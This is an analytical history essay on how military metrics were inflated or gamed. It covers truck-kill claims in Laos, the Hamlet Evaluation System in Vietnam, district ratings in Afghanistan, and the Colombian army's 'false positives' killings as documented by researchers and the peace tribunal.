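During Commando Hunt V the Air Force tried to check claims on video, as Ukraine later did with drone strikes. AC-130 crews recorded video from their television and infrared sensors, and photo interpreters looked for the hits. They could confirm no more than half, and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck. Some real hits could not be confirmed because counting a truck as destroyed required a fire or explosion, which tended to blind the cameras. AC-130s accounted for 12,741 of the season's claims, so doubts about their hits applied to most of the total.

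The Air Force later revised its scoring criteria, which cut the Commando Hunt V figure by about 1,500 trucks, or 7 per cent, to more than 19,000.

Comparing the claims with the size of the fleet raises much larger doubts. When the campaign ended, Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. American aircraft would have had to hit the whole fleet about six times in less than seven months to reach the claimed total of 20,926. Some trucks could have been repaired and hit again, but about half the claims were for trucks destroyed, and North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force until 1968, later said that claims were at times twice the entire truck inventory.

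Claims against anti-aircraft guns had the same problem. The Seventh Air Force estimated that it destroyed or damaged 750 guns during Commando Hunt III, roughly all the guns the enemy had in action there. But by its own count, the number in action rose by about 150 over the same months.

### How the North Vietnamese adapted

A string of sensors could monitor only a road that the Air Force had already found. North Vietnamese engineers kept building new roads, including bypasses around the strings, and hid them under trellises of vines and cut branches. By January 1973 trucks could drive the length of the trail without leaving cover except to cross streams.

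The North Vietnamese also tried to defeat the sensors themselves. General Dinh Duc Thieu, who headed their logistics department, said his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run by the aircraft's gentler dive and the seemingly slower fall of what it dropped. Once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor was, they could find and destroy it, avoid it, or perhaps play recorded truck noises near it. Anti-aircraft guns made replacing sensors dangerous because aircraft had to fly low, straight and level to plant them. The estimated number of guns in southern Laos rose from 166 to 621 during the first campaign. In February 1971 the Seventh Air Force temporarily stopped planting sensors near Tchepone, a supply hub, and near two of the main passes from North Vietnam.

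During Commando Hunt VII, convoys also drove in the gap between the Air Force's day and night patrols. Daytime aircraft tended to return to base late in the afternoon, while the AC-130s waited for darkness because twilight blinded their infrared sensors and made the planes easy to see. When attacked, drivers abandoned their trucks if they had to, so the North Vietnamese kept the men who knew the trail best.

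Little of this lowered the Air Force's score, because its statistics counted burning decoys as kills and omitted trucks on roads it had not discovered.

### How honest reports could mislead

To estimate what reached the South, analysts converted trucks and explosions into tons. In the first campaign they assumed a destroyed truck meant 2.09 tons lost and a damaged one 0.52. In Commando Hunt III they counted one ton for a truck heading south and nothing for one heading north. They valued each secondary explosion or fire at 750 pounds of supplies until 24 March 1970, and at 1,000 pounds after that, because new intelligence suggested the depots were fuller than previously thought. Crews reported 21,552 secondary explosions in depots and truck parks that season. Those explosions would represent about 8,100 tons at the lower value and 10,800 at the higher.

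The analysts then did a subtraction:

tons delivered = tons entering Laos − tons destroyed − tons used on the trail

For Commando Hunt III this was 66,196 − 31,954 − 15,266 = 18,976. The most likely errors all made the campaign look better by lowering the estimate of what got through. The first figure was too low if trucks used roads without sensors, and the second was too high if crews counted decoys or counted the same truck twice. If only half the claimed losses were real, about 35,000 tons arrived, 84 per cent more than the official figure.

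The first of these errors certainly happened. The Seventh Air Force found that its early estimates for Commando Hunt III had understated the cargo entering Laos by 38 per cent, because it had missed a new pipeline and some important sensors had failed early. It corrected the final report. After the 1972 invasion, C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about, which were just part of the routes into South Vietnam.

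The figures could be wrong even if everyone reported honestly. A sensor could detect real vibration, an analyst could reasonably infer a convoy, a pilot could truthfully report a fire, and a statistician could apply the agreed tonnage, but none of them saw what arrived. Some people probably did exaggerate, which would have made the figures worse. One special operations commander suspected that forward air controllers, the pilots who found targets and directed strikes, were telling commanders what they wanted to hear.

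The CIA's roadwatch teams, which observed the trail from the ground, provided a partial check on the sensors. In the summer of 1969 Task Force Alpha concluded that the trail was effectively closed, mainly by rain. Roadwatch teams largely agreed, but during the worst of the July downpour they found moderate traffic on one route, where the North Vietnamese had laid logs over the soft ground. Air Force headquarters had reasons to prefer sensors, since the teams' reports were slow and often vague, and the Air Force had to stop bombing wherever a team was present. When the Seventh Air Force surveyed aircrew and staff after the first campaign, none of the 159 respondents named roadwatch reports as the main influence on their mission planning.

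In 1970, officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department objected that both the counting and the conversion into tons were open to large errors. The CIA called the method a "numbers game" and wanted to judge the bombing by the fighting in South Vietnam. It argued that the bombing was at most an inconvenience if the enemy could still fight when he chose. The Defense Intelligence Agency, however, backed the Air Force, which kept using essentially the same method.

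Later estimates varied widely. Momyer thought about a quarter of the cargo got through in 1970–71, twice the share first reported. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office that analysed the war, suggested that more than two thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics, although his own headquarters had reported that only 18 per cent of the cargo reached the South in the first campaign.

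### The case for the campaign

The bombing may have worked even if the truck count was inflated. Pacific Air Forces' *Project CHECO Southeast Asia Report* on Igloo White through 1969 judged the system an effective source of real-time intelligence. Nalty records severe hunger among communist forces south of Da Nang in 1969, and Jones believed that shortages had prevented another attack that year on the scale of Tet. Momyer pointed to the lack of a major offensive in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and the South was vulnerable.

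These arguments use a better measure than trucks, but the evidence is ambiguous. The communists had lost many men and supplies in the Tet Offensive itself. They also had good reason to wait in 1971, because more American troops were leaving every month. A Defense Department review accepted that the bombing had destroyed supplies and delayed deliveries, but could not establish how much, or whether the enemy was short of supplies or had chosen to wait.

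The bombing forced North Vietnam to commit tens of thousands of people to running, repairing and defending the trail, and many of them died. But North Vietnam's allies paid for the trucks. The United States spent about $2.1 billion on surveillance equipment, laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications, plus about $200 million a year to operate the system. The officials who reviewed the campaign in 1970 thought the barrier cost far more than the trucks it destroyed.

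Thayer thought the bombing probably did limit how much fighting the enemy could sustain in the South, but that the limit was high because enemy forces needed so few supplies. In 1969 some officials estimated that they needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. As long as the North Vietnamese could choose when to fight, they could make up for lost cargo by waiting. They gave up much of that freedom when they invaded the South in 1972 and committed to long battles that used up supplies quickly. By then American aircraft had mostly shifted from the trail to attacking the invading army, North Vietnam's ports, and the railways and roads behind the front.

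## Scoring villages and districts in Vietnam and Afghanistan

American commanders could learn little from counts of dead soldiers and burning trucks about whether South Vietnam's government could hold and run the countryside. In January 1967 they began to measure this with the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a composite score given to thousands of rural settlements every month. Nearly half a century later, the American-led coalition in Afghanistan graded districts for much the same reason. Both systems covered far more than a body count, but most of the information still came from officers under pressure to show progress.

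### Eighteen indicators and one letter

HES replaced reports that officials compiled by hand, which mostly covered security and the government's presence in each province. Daddis found that some villages in those reports had changed from secure to Viet Cong-controlled only because an official had reclassified them. In the autumn of 1966 McNamara told the CIA to design a better system. The agency started from a table that the Marines used in the northern provinces and wanted a form that advisers could fill in quickly and a computer could process.

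The advisers were Americans who worked alongside South Vietnamese officials in the districts. More than 250 of them each graded an average of 37 hamlets a month. A hamlet was a small settlement, and a typical village contained five. From May 1967 the advisers came under CORDS, the organisation that ran American support for pacification. Its head was Robert Komer, a civilian with the rank of ambassador.

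NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), the US National Archives' guide to the surviving data, gives the scoring rules. The adviser marked each hamlet from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as enemy attacks and the state of the local defences, and nine concerned development, such as schools and economic progress. A computer in Saigon added up the marks and turned the total into a letter:

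| Total marks | Grade |
|---|---|
| 81–90 | A |
| 63–80 | B |
| 45–62 | C |
| 27–44 | D |
| 18–26 | E |

In a hamlet rated A, the Viet Cong had gone, government officials lived there and residents' welfare needs were met. In a hamlet rated E, the officials were ineffective and spent their nights elsewhere. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received no marks and counted as "VC". Pentagon analysts used the results in reports for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and the president.

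Because the marks were added together, high development marks could offset low security marks. A hamlet with 2s for security and 5s for development would total 9 × 2 + 9 × 5 = 63 and earn a B. Even with the worst possible security marks, it would total 54 and earn a C, a grade roughly equivalent to "secure" in the old reports. Few real hamlets can have had such marks, since schools and markets do badly under attack. But CORDS could raise the development marks by building things, even if no one became safer. A minimum security mark for each grade would have prevented this, much as a hard constraint stops a weapon from trading more damage for more kills.

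HES let CORDS follow what its many programmes were doing. William Knowlton, an officer on MACV's pacification staff, thought the earlier ratings were far too crude. In Kinnard's survey of Army generals, 75 per cent said that HES had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise. They judged the body count much more harshly. Komer described pacification as a process of bringing people over to the government's side. This was the hardest thing to capture, and the worksheet gave advisers little room to record whether it was happening.

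### Pressure on the graders

Using eighteen indicators reduces the effect of some errors, because an adviser who is too harsh on one and too generous on another makes mistakes that partly cancel out. It does not help when the adviser is too generous on all of them. An extra half mark on each indicator adds 9 points to the total, which is half the width of the C band and enough to raise many hamlets by a grade.

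Advisers had good reasons to score hamlets generously. One first lieutenant, who took up his post around the time the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, lowered the security grades of his hamlets. Several colonels from corps headquarters promptly called him to a tense meeting to explain the change. Another officer who got a similar reception said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. A CORDS officer remembered "a bit of grade creep" even where little had changed. After a May 1967 briefing on HES, Westmoreland wrote in his journal that optimism seemed to have distorted the reports once again.

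Even advisers who wanted to be accurate often could not tell what was happening in their districts. One observer at the time estimated that 99 per cent of them had neither the language nor the cultural knowledge to do so. They relied on interpreters and local chiefs, and many of the chiefs spoke guardedly because they expected the Viet Cong to be there long after the Americans had left.

Headquarters warned in internal papers that the grades might not be reliable until the middle of 1967, but it gave them to the press before confirming them. From May to October it reported steady gains in the number of A hamlets, and in December Komer held a news conference about the system. This publicity probably made downgrades even less welcome, because each one undercut a claim of progress headquarters had already made.

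HES also added to the data that MACV collected but seldom analysed. It generated about 90,000 pages of reports a month, according to Daddis's History News Network essay *Judging What's Vital*. At commanders' conferences, staff officers showed Westmoreland 65 charts in the progress briefing alone. The officer who gave the briefing recalled that no senior general took more interest in one indicator than another.

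### Facts in, grades out

The Pentagon hired a research contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the grades. Its American and Vietnamese researchers compared the advisers' grades for April 1967 with their own observations and with the opinions of hamlet residents and chiefs. They found that the advisers were not applying a common standard.

The Pentagon then redesigned the system so that advisers would report facts and a computer would calculate scores from them. After a trial in the second half of 1969, the new version came into use in 1970. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, by the economists Dell and Querubin (2017), reconstructs how it worked from the original tapes and uncatalogued papers. Advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, with help from South Vietnamese officials. Most of the questions were used to calculate 19 topic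 scores.

For each topic, the computer began by treating the five grades as equally likely. It then applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(grade | answers) ∝ P(grade) × P(answer 1 | grade) × P(answer 2 | grade) × …

In an invented example, 90 per cent of A hamlets report no attack in a given month, against 70 per cent of B hamlets, 50 per cent of Cs, 30 per cent of Ds and 10 per cent of Es. If a hamlet reports no attack, the probabilities that it is an A, B, C, D or E are 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. With 5 points for an A and 1 for an E, its expected score is 3.8, which the computer rounds to 4, or a B. Three more equally favourable answers would raise the score to 4.6, and the hamlet would get an A.

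The computer then combined the rounded topic scores two or three at a time until it had a single security grade. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on one topic could therefore get a lower grade than an otherwise identical neighbour that scored 4.50.

The probabilities were classified and kept from the advisers, which removed some of the old opportunities to inflate scores. An adviser could no longer simply decide that a hamlet deserved a B, or work out which answer would push it above the threshold. Dell and Querubin checked whether an unusual number of hamlets scored just above the thresholds, which would have suggested manipulation, and found no such pattern.

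But an adviser didn't need to know the weights to realise that reporting a guerrilla attack would count against a hamlet. Anyone who wanted better grades could make every answer slightly more favourable without producing a cluster of scores at the thresholds. David Donovan, who watched officers collect the data during his tour in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the forms or delegated them, and inflated the answers over time. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, partly because scores tended to fall during the years they studied. That decline is evidence against steadily growing inflation, although conditions could have worsened faster than the scores did.

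Some of the "facts" also required judgement. One question, reproduced in the *Data Appendix* to a later economic study, was whether a village had uncultivated farmland and, if so, whether bad security was the main reason. An adviser could see that a field was uncultivated but might have to guess why.

The central rules were uniform but not necessarily correct. The designers had obtained at least some of the probabilities by sending questionnaires to officers in the field, whose answers varied widely. They threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring to give more weight to political factors, such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's underground organisation, so a hamlet's grade could change even if none of its answers did. NARA records that Vietnamese officials took over the reporting when the American advisers left in 1972, so the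 government was in effect assessing its own performance in the last years of HES.

### How low grades brought bombs

Later researchers have found the data imperfect but informative. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) reported in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* that killings of civilians varied with how much control each side had over an area, as theories of civil war had predicted. This pattern would have been unlikely if the grades had no connection to reality. But Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, concludes that HES could not adequately capture the dynamics of the war, especially the movement of refugees. Such movement can greatly affect figures such as the share of the population living in secure hamlets. If half the population is secure and a fifth of the other half flees to safe towns, the secure share rises from 50 to 60 per cent even though no hamlet has become safer.

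The grades also affected where strikes fell. Planners scheduled most air strikes in advance, without up-to-the-minute intelligence, and considered a hamlet's security grade along with enemy movements and the positions of friendly troops. Dell and Querubin used the rounding as a natural experiment, comparing hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it, which had been much alike until then. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for the hamlets just below, against an average of 28 per cent. There was no such gap after the 1969 trial, when the computer produced grades but nobody circulated them. This is strong evidence that the grade itself caused the extra strikes.

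The strikes made things worse for the government. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Some of these figures come from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) itself, but opinion surveys and separate military records show effects in the same direction. The estimates apply to places that planners hit because of a low grade, and may not hold where planners had good intelligence about a particular target.

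Bombing therefore lowered a hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely. The redesign had made the grades harder for advisers to manipulate, but it did not change how planners used them. Planners saw only each hamlet's final grade, so they could not tell whether a hamlet had missed a B by a hundredth of a point or by a wide margin.

### Redesigning the ratings in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the coalition at first relied on simple counts, such as troops trained, roads built and roadside bombs found. White (2017), in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, explains why these were hard to interpret. A fall in attacks or in contacts with the enemy might only mean that the insurgents or the American patrols had moved, or it might mean that the insurgents had won and had nobody left to fight.

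Headquarters sent field staff so many requests for information that some staff made up results to "satisfy the beast". Officers turned the answers into maps coloured by perceived stability, which critics called "coloring book assessments". In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition's commander, switched to a strategy centred on the population, and American officials looked for measures that suited it.

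They tried at least four new frameworks. The most widely used began by asking villagers whether their village's population had changed in the past year, what the village's biggest problems were, who could solve them and what should be done first. Thousands of people trained in the method and many found it useful, but others complained that the interviews influenced the answers. In 2012 a study by USAID, the American development agency, found that the method had not solved the problem. By 2013 USAID was introducing another one.

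White found that nobody had used any of the new frameworks as their designers intended. Agencies working in the same area used different ones, and staff turned over quickly. Above all, the mission and its desired end state were never clear, so each user measured progress towards their own interpretation. Daddis describes a similar problem at MACV, and better questions could not have solved it in either war.

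The coalition also repeatedly redesigned its ratings of Afghan army and police units. The first scheme relied heavily on staffing, equipment and training levels. In 2010 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, found that it had overstated what units could do. The top grade in the next scheme was originally "independent", but the coalition renamed it "independent with advisors", which let a unit reach the top grade while still depending on foreign help. A third scheme followed in 2013.

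### The end of the district ratings

From about 2015, NATO's Resolute Support mission rated Afghanistan's 407 districts. Its regional commands judged whether each district was under government or insurgent control or influence, or contested, according to a SIGAR analyst on the agency's *Operation Oversight* podcast.

In late July 2018 the military put 226 districts under government control or influence, 49 under the Taliban and 132 in the contested group. The government's share had fallen by 16 percentage points in three years, to 55.5 per cent. Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* compared these figures with the website's own ratings, which put 145 districts under the government, 52 under the Taliban and 199 in the contested group. The two counts were close for the Taliban but differed by 81 districts for the government, mostly because the raters drew the line between "influence" and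 "contested" differently.

The outside ratings were useful because they showed that this boundary was a matter of judgement, and they did not depend on officers whose own performance was in question. But a website could not observe hundreds of districts closely, and its judgement about the boundary was not necessarily better than the military's. SIGAR was also independent, but it published the mission's ratings rather than producing its own, so it could report on them only as long as the mission supplied them.

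In March 2019 the mission told SIGAR that it had stopped producing the ratings, the last of which dated from October 2018. According to SIGAR, the mission said they were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander, General Scott Miller. Afghan Studies Center (2019) gives a second reason, "uncertainty in the models" behind the data. The ratings had shown the government steadily losing ground, as VOA pointed out, so the timing gave reason for suspicion.

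The mission's first reason may still have been true, since a commander can learn very little about what to do in a district from a quarterly label of "contested". But White distinguishes two purposes of assessment, measuring progress and helping commanders adapt, and Congress and the public needed the ratings for the first. SIGAR called them the only unclassified measure from the mission that consistently tracked changes in security on the ground, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019). It added that they could not by themselves indicate whether the campaign was succeeding. The number of attacks the enemy started was one of the few public measures left, and it has the ambiguity that White describes.

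### From colour codes to written assessments

By then American analysts had been arguing for years about how to replace the coloured maps. Ben Connable, a former Marine intelligence officer at the research organisation RAND, studied Vietnam and Afghanistan for *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). He concluded that headquarters relied too much on combined numerical data that were often inaccurate and misleading. The same number of attacks can mean different things in two neighbouring valleys, and adding them together hides the difference. Connable proposed "contextual assessment", in which commanders at each level would write an account of their own area, using numbers where they help. Higher headquarters would build on these accounts without averaging them into a score.

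Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, argued in *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (2011) that the choice of metrics was only part of the problem. He wrote that doctrine gave staffs confusing guidance, few of them had proper training, and assessment had no powerful sponsor within the armed forces. A 2012 CNA proposal noted that senior leaders found existing assessment schemes unhelpful, partly because analysts did not fully understand what commanders expected of them.

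An essay in Small Wars Journal criticized measures in Afghanistan for concentrating on enemy activity and urged commanders to adopt something like HES. The recommendation had some merit, since HES at least included questions about schools and local government.

Officers can inflate written assessments as well as grades. A commander who would have marked a C hamlet as a B can as easily describe it as "fragile but improving". When the military took over pacification in 1967, a civilian official in the field predicted that he and his colleagues would be unable to send in factual reports if they were critical. His worry was about the chain of command, so it applied to written reports as much as to grades. HES had replaced narrative reports that McNamara considered inadequate.

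A clear advantage of written assessments is that they can include reasons someone else can check. If an adviser writes that the enemy destroyed a platoon two miles away last month, a colonel can dispute the new grade but can't easily deny the event. But it is harder to compare 407 written accounts than 407 ratings, or to know whether "improving" means the same as it did last quarter. The district ratings were crude, but anyone could see whether they were rising or falling.

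The best scoring system would probably combine a few questions that stay the same from year to year, a written reason for every change of grade, and occasional checks by people outside the chain of command, like those Simulmatics made in hamlets in 1967. None of this would help much unless senior officers questioned upgrades as closely as downgrades. Militaries still fall well short of this. In *Military Assessment Fundamentals*, Moten (2025) describes current practice as uneven and says that traditional methods still concentrate largely on measures of performance.

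## Rewards for kills in the Colombian army

In the 2000s, high body counts helped officers' careers in Colombia's army, as they had in the American military in Vietnam. The army also offered soldiers cash, medals and extra leave for kills. Some troops responded by killing civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives", after the "positive" results that commanders demanded.

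Colombia had been fighting left-wing guerrillas for decades when Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002. Peace talks with the largest group, the FARC, had collapsed, and voters wanted a tougher approach. Under Uribe's Democratic Security policy, the armed forces grew from 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to roughly 430,000 by the end of the decade. The killings began before the policy but became far more common under it. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) links the increase to new rewards for killing guerrillas and to the lack of a working check on those who claimed them.

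### What a kill was worth

The best-known document is Directive 29, a secret order of November 2005 that the press later obtained. It set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. Nobody had to authorise an operation in advance, and a unit could justify a killing with intelligence it produced afterwards.

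The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for the groups' top leaders. Rewards for ordinary fighters were smaller but unlimited in number, and these kills were the easiest to fake. Many people would check the identity of a dead FARC commander, but few outside a victim's family could say whether an unknown young man had been a guerrilla.

A presidential decree of May 2006 added bonuses of up to 12 months' salary for operations "of national importance". The bonuses went to very senior people, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not think they led directly to false positives. Uribe revoked the decree a year later.

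Leave and promotion probably mattered more to most soldiers. Human Rights Watch found that from 2002 the army rewarded combat kills with time off, promotions, medals and training courses. One soldier told Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off before important holidays. The army rewarded one sergeant with a human rights course in the United States, and he went back to the killings when he returned.

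Officers also competed with each other. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, said his brigade's commander set targets for kills, forced out people who missed them, and wanted the brigade to top the army's ranking. A ranking increases the pressure because every fake kill in one brigade raises the number the others need to keep their place.

### How soldiers faked a kill

Soldiers generally chose victims from the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. ABColombia's *Macro Caso Case 03* describes how units found them. In some cases paramilitaries, who were also fighting the guerrillas, gave officers the names of supposed guerrilla supporters in return for being allowed to move freely and control territory. In others, recruiters promised young men from poor areas a job in another part of the country, and soldiers killed them when they arrived.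 Prosecutors and judges later identified paid recruiters, and Análisis Urbano reports that two civilians were charged with handing victims to soldiers for money.

The soldiers then dressed some of the dead in guerrilla uniforms and put weapons on them that they had bought illegally or kept, unregistered, from earlier operations. The staging could be careless. Photographs published by the magazine *Semana* in 2010 show one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with a finger on the trigger of a gun that had not been fired.

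Passing off a murder as a combat kill also required paperwork. Colonel Hernán Mejía commanded the La Popa battalion near the Venezuelan border. According to Justice Info's *Colonel Mejía’s conviction and the countdown for transitional justice*, judges found that he controlled the battalion's operations, reports and numbers, and that after one murder he gave orders to make it look like legitimate combat. Outside the army, local prosecutors were supposed to examine combat deaths and pass suspicious ones to a judge. Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

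Outsiders had reason to doubt the body count in Operation Speedy Express because so few weapons were captured. Colombian soldiers could produce a body, a uniform and a gun for each claimed kill, so asking for more physical evidence would have exposed only the clumsiest fakes. Investigators had to find out who the dead person was, usually from the family.

The national totals did give reason to doubt the reported results. Official figures for 2002 to 2007 implied that the state had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas, when estimates put their strength at about 15,000. Recruitment could explain part of that gap, as replacement trucks could explain part of the gap in Laos, but the gap is large.

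Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast, who warns against performance pay where one person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". In Colombia the same unit decided who was a guerrilla, killed him and reported the result.

### A model in which the second task does harm

In Holmström and Milgrom's basic model, a bonus for measured work draws effort away from useful work that nobody can measure. Acemoglu and colleagues replace the useful task with a harmful one that an officer can pass off as the measured one. The officer chooses an amount of good effort, a_T, which kills real guerrillas, and an amount of bad effort, a_F, which kills civilians on purpose. Leaving out accidents, his superiors see

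score = a_T + α·a_F + noise

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a false kill passes for a real one. Effective courts bring α close to 0.

The officer receives a fixed wage plus πs for each point of the score. The power of the incentives is s, and π is how much he cares about them, which is more if he badly wants a promotion. Effort of either kind is costly, and δ describes how far one kind makes the other more costly. If the two are otherwise equally costly, he chooses

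a_F = πs(α − δ) / (1 − δ²)

a_T = πs(1 − αδ) / (1 − δ²)

as long as α is greater than δ. If it is not, he makes no bad effort.

Suppose πs is 1 and δ is 0.2. With very weak courts (α = 0.8), bad effort is 0.63 and good effort is 0.88. Doubling the reward doubles both, so more guerrillas and more civilians are killed. At the original reward, better courts (α = 0.3) cut bad effort to 0.10 and raise good effort to 0.98, because the officer spends less of his capacity on fakes. Once α falls to 0.2, bad effort is zero however large the reward. This sharp cut-off depends on the model's simple cost function, but it illustrates why the army could not judge whether its rewards were safe without considering who checked the claims.

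The model can also be used to test whether false positives rose because the campaign had intensified, since soldiers who fight harder may kill more civilians by accident. The full model includes such accidents. If they were the main cause, weak courts would make real fighting more rewarding, because officers could count the accidental deaths too, and both guerrilla and civilian deaths should be higher where courts are weak. If soldiers were murdering civilians, weak courts should raise only the false kills.

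Officers in the model can also gain from making the courts weaker, and the most ambitious officers gain most.

### Colonels, generals and courts

To test these predictions, Acemoglu and colleagues needed officers who responded more strongly than others to the same rewards. They found them among colonels who commanded brigades. The army was creating brigades faster than it could produce generals, so it put colonels in charge of some. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career and requires the approval of Congress. A colonel with a brigade therefore had much to gain from a high kill count and had the troops to produce one.

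The study follows 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Data on killings come from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that uses press reports and information from clergy and other local sources. The researchers identified each brigade's commander from news stories and archived copies of the army's website. They measured the weakness of local courts by complaints against judicial officials as a share of all complaints against public servants in 1995–99. They treat 2003 to 2008 as the period of high-powered incentives.

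| Yearly average per municipality | 2000–02 | 2003–08 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with false kills | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Incidents with real kills | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Incidents with false kills became 13 times as common during the incentive period. The number of incidents with real kills hardly changed, but the number of fighters killed in them fell by almost a third, partly because the guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas.

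These national averages could reflect many other changes in the war, so the main analysis compares how municipalities changed over the same years. False kills rose more where colonels led more of the brigades, and also where courts were weaker. Real kills also rose somewhat more under colonels, but they did not rise more where courts were weak. The model predicts this pattern for deliberate murder, and accidents would not easily explain it.

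The researchers then estimated what would have happened with the same rewards but different commanders or courts. If generals had led every brigade, there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer false kills and about 2 per cent fewer real ones. If the courts in every municipality had been as good as the best, there would have been about 10 per cent fewer false kills and 1 or 2 per cent more real ones. By these estimates, better checks would have saved civilians with little effect on the number of real kills.

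Both effects are small next to a thirteenfold increase. One reason is that colonels held only about 22 per cent of the commands in those years. Where colonels led every brigade, the estimates imply roughly a quarter more incidents than the average. The measure of the courts is also narrow. If almost all killings by soldiers went unpunished nationally, even the municipalities with the fewest complaints probably had poor courts, and the study cannot show what good courts would have achieved. It also does not estimate what would have happened without the rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues think that removing the rewards might have mattered much more than changing the commanders or the courts, but the evidence for this is the national trend.

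The researchers state that their estimates are not causal effects, because something else may have changed over time in the areas that colonels ran. Several checks make this less likely. The areas with more colonels or weaker courts were not already diverging from the rest in 2002. The differences also disappeared in 2009, although colonels led more brigades by then, which counts against the idea that colonels were simply worse at controlling their troops. The result for courts is more robust than the result for rank. When the researchers allow each municipality its own long-term trend, the effect of colonels shrinks by 30 to 50 per cent and is statistically significant only if they assume that the incentives strengthened each year.

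The CINEP data are also incomplete. They include 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011, about a fifth of the number that Colombia's peace tribunal has since documented over a similar period. CINEP probably missed more cases where institutions were weak, which would mean that the study understates the effect of weak courts.

The courts also appear to have deteriorated. During the incentive period, complaints against judicial officials, as a share of all complaints, rose by about 1.5 percentage points more where colonels led every brigade than where generals did. This is a substantial change, since the average share was about 7 per cent. It fits the prediction that ambitious officers would weaken the institutions that might expose them, and there is separate testimony that some officers corrupted or obstructed the judiciary. But the share in the same areas was also unusual in 2002, before the incentives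 began. This anomaly disappears when the researchers remove extreme observations, but they still advise some caution about the result.

Stronger incentives did not measurably improve security. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks fell no faster under colonels, who had more to gain from kills, than under generals, and the government's own attacks became less frequent. Nationwide, however, guerrilla attacks dropped by two thirds between 2000–02 and 2003–08, and Uribe's supporters can fairly point to that drop. The study does not explain the drop, which could have come from the larger army, the guerrillas' retreat or rewards that worked everywhere.

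### What the peace tribunal found

Most of what is known about orders from superiors comes from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal Colombia set up under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. It tries soldiers and guerrillas. Those who admit their crimes, tell the truth and make reparation avoid prison, while those convicted after contesting the charges face up to 20 years.

In 2021 the tribunal put the number of false positives at 6,402. *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) explains that the tribunal raised the figure in April 2026 after drawing on victims' reports and the records of several state bodies. Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* notes that the older figure covers 2002 to 2008 and the newer one 1990 to 2016, so they are not directly comparable. By November the total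 had reached 7,961, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026).

These totals combine many databases. The tribunal has established the circumstances of a smaller number of deaths, 2,702 between 2002 and 2008. About three quarters of them occurred from 2005 to 2008, and the worst year was 2007, with 856.

Neither total shows what share of the army's reported kills was false. The JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of the deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast reported as operational results between 2002 and 2008. Of 796 deaths, 604 (76 per cent) were unlawful killings, so the reported number was about four times the number of lawful kills. That share is higher than even the upper estimate for Speedy Express and comes from checking individual deaths, but it may not hold for the rest of the country.

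The tribunal's ruling of November 2026 named ten retired generals as among those most responsible for the killings from 2005 to 2008. It attributes earlier killings to causes including hostility to supposed guerrilla sympathisers, collusion with paramilitaries and pressure for results. It describes how, from 2005, the army consolidated a de facto policy of treating combat kills as the main indicator of success, and units across the country murdered people to satisfy it.

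General Mario Montoya led the army from February 2006 to November 2008. Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that the tribunal found he made body counting an institutional policy, set up ways to conceal the killings and took measures that only appeared to deal with them. According to Justice Info, he used to tell subordinates to bring him "litres of blood". Montoya and two of the other generals have refused to accept responsibility, so prosecutors must prove the case against them at trial. The tribunal has asked the other seven to admit their part.

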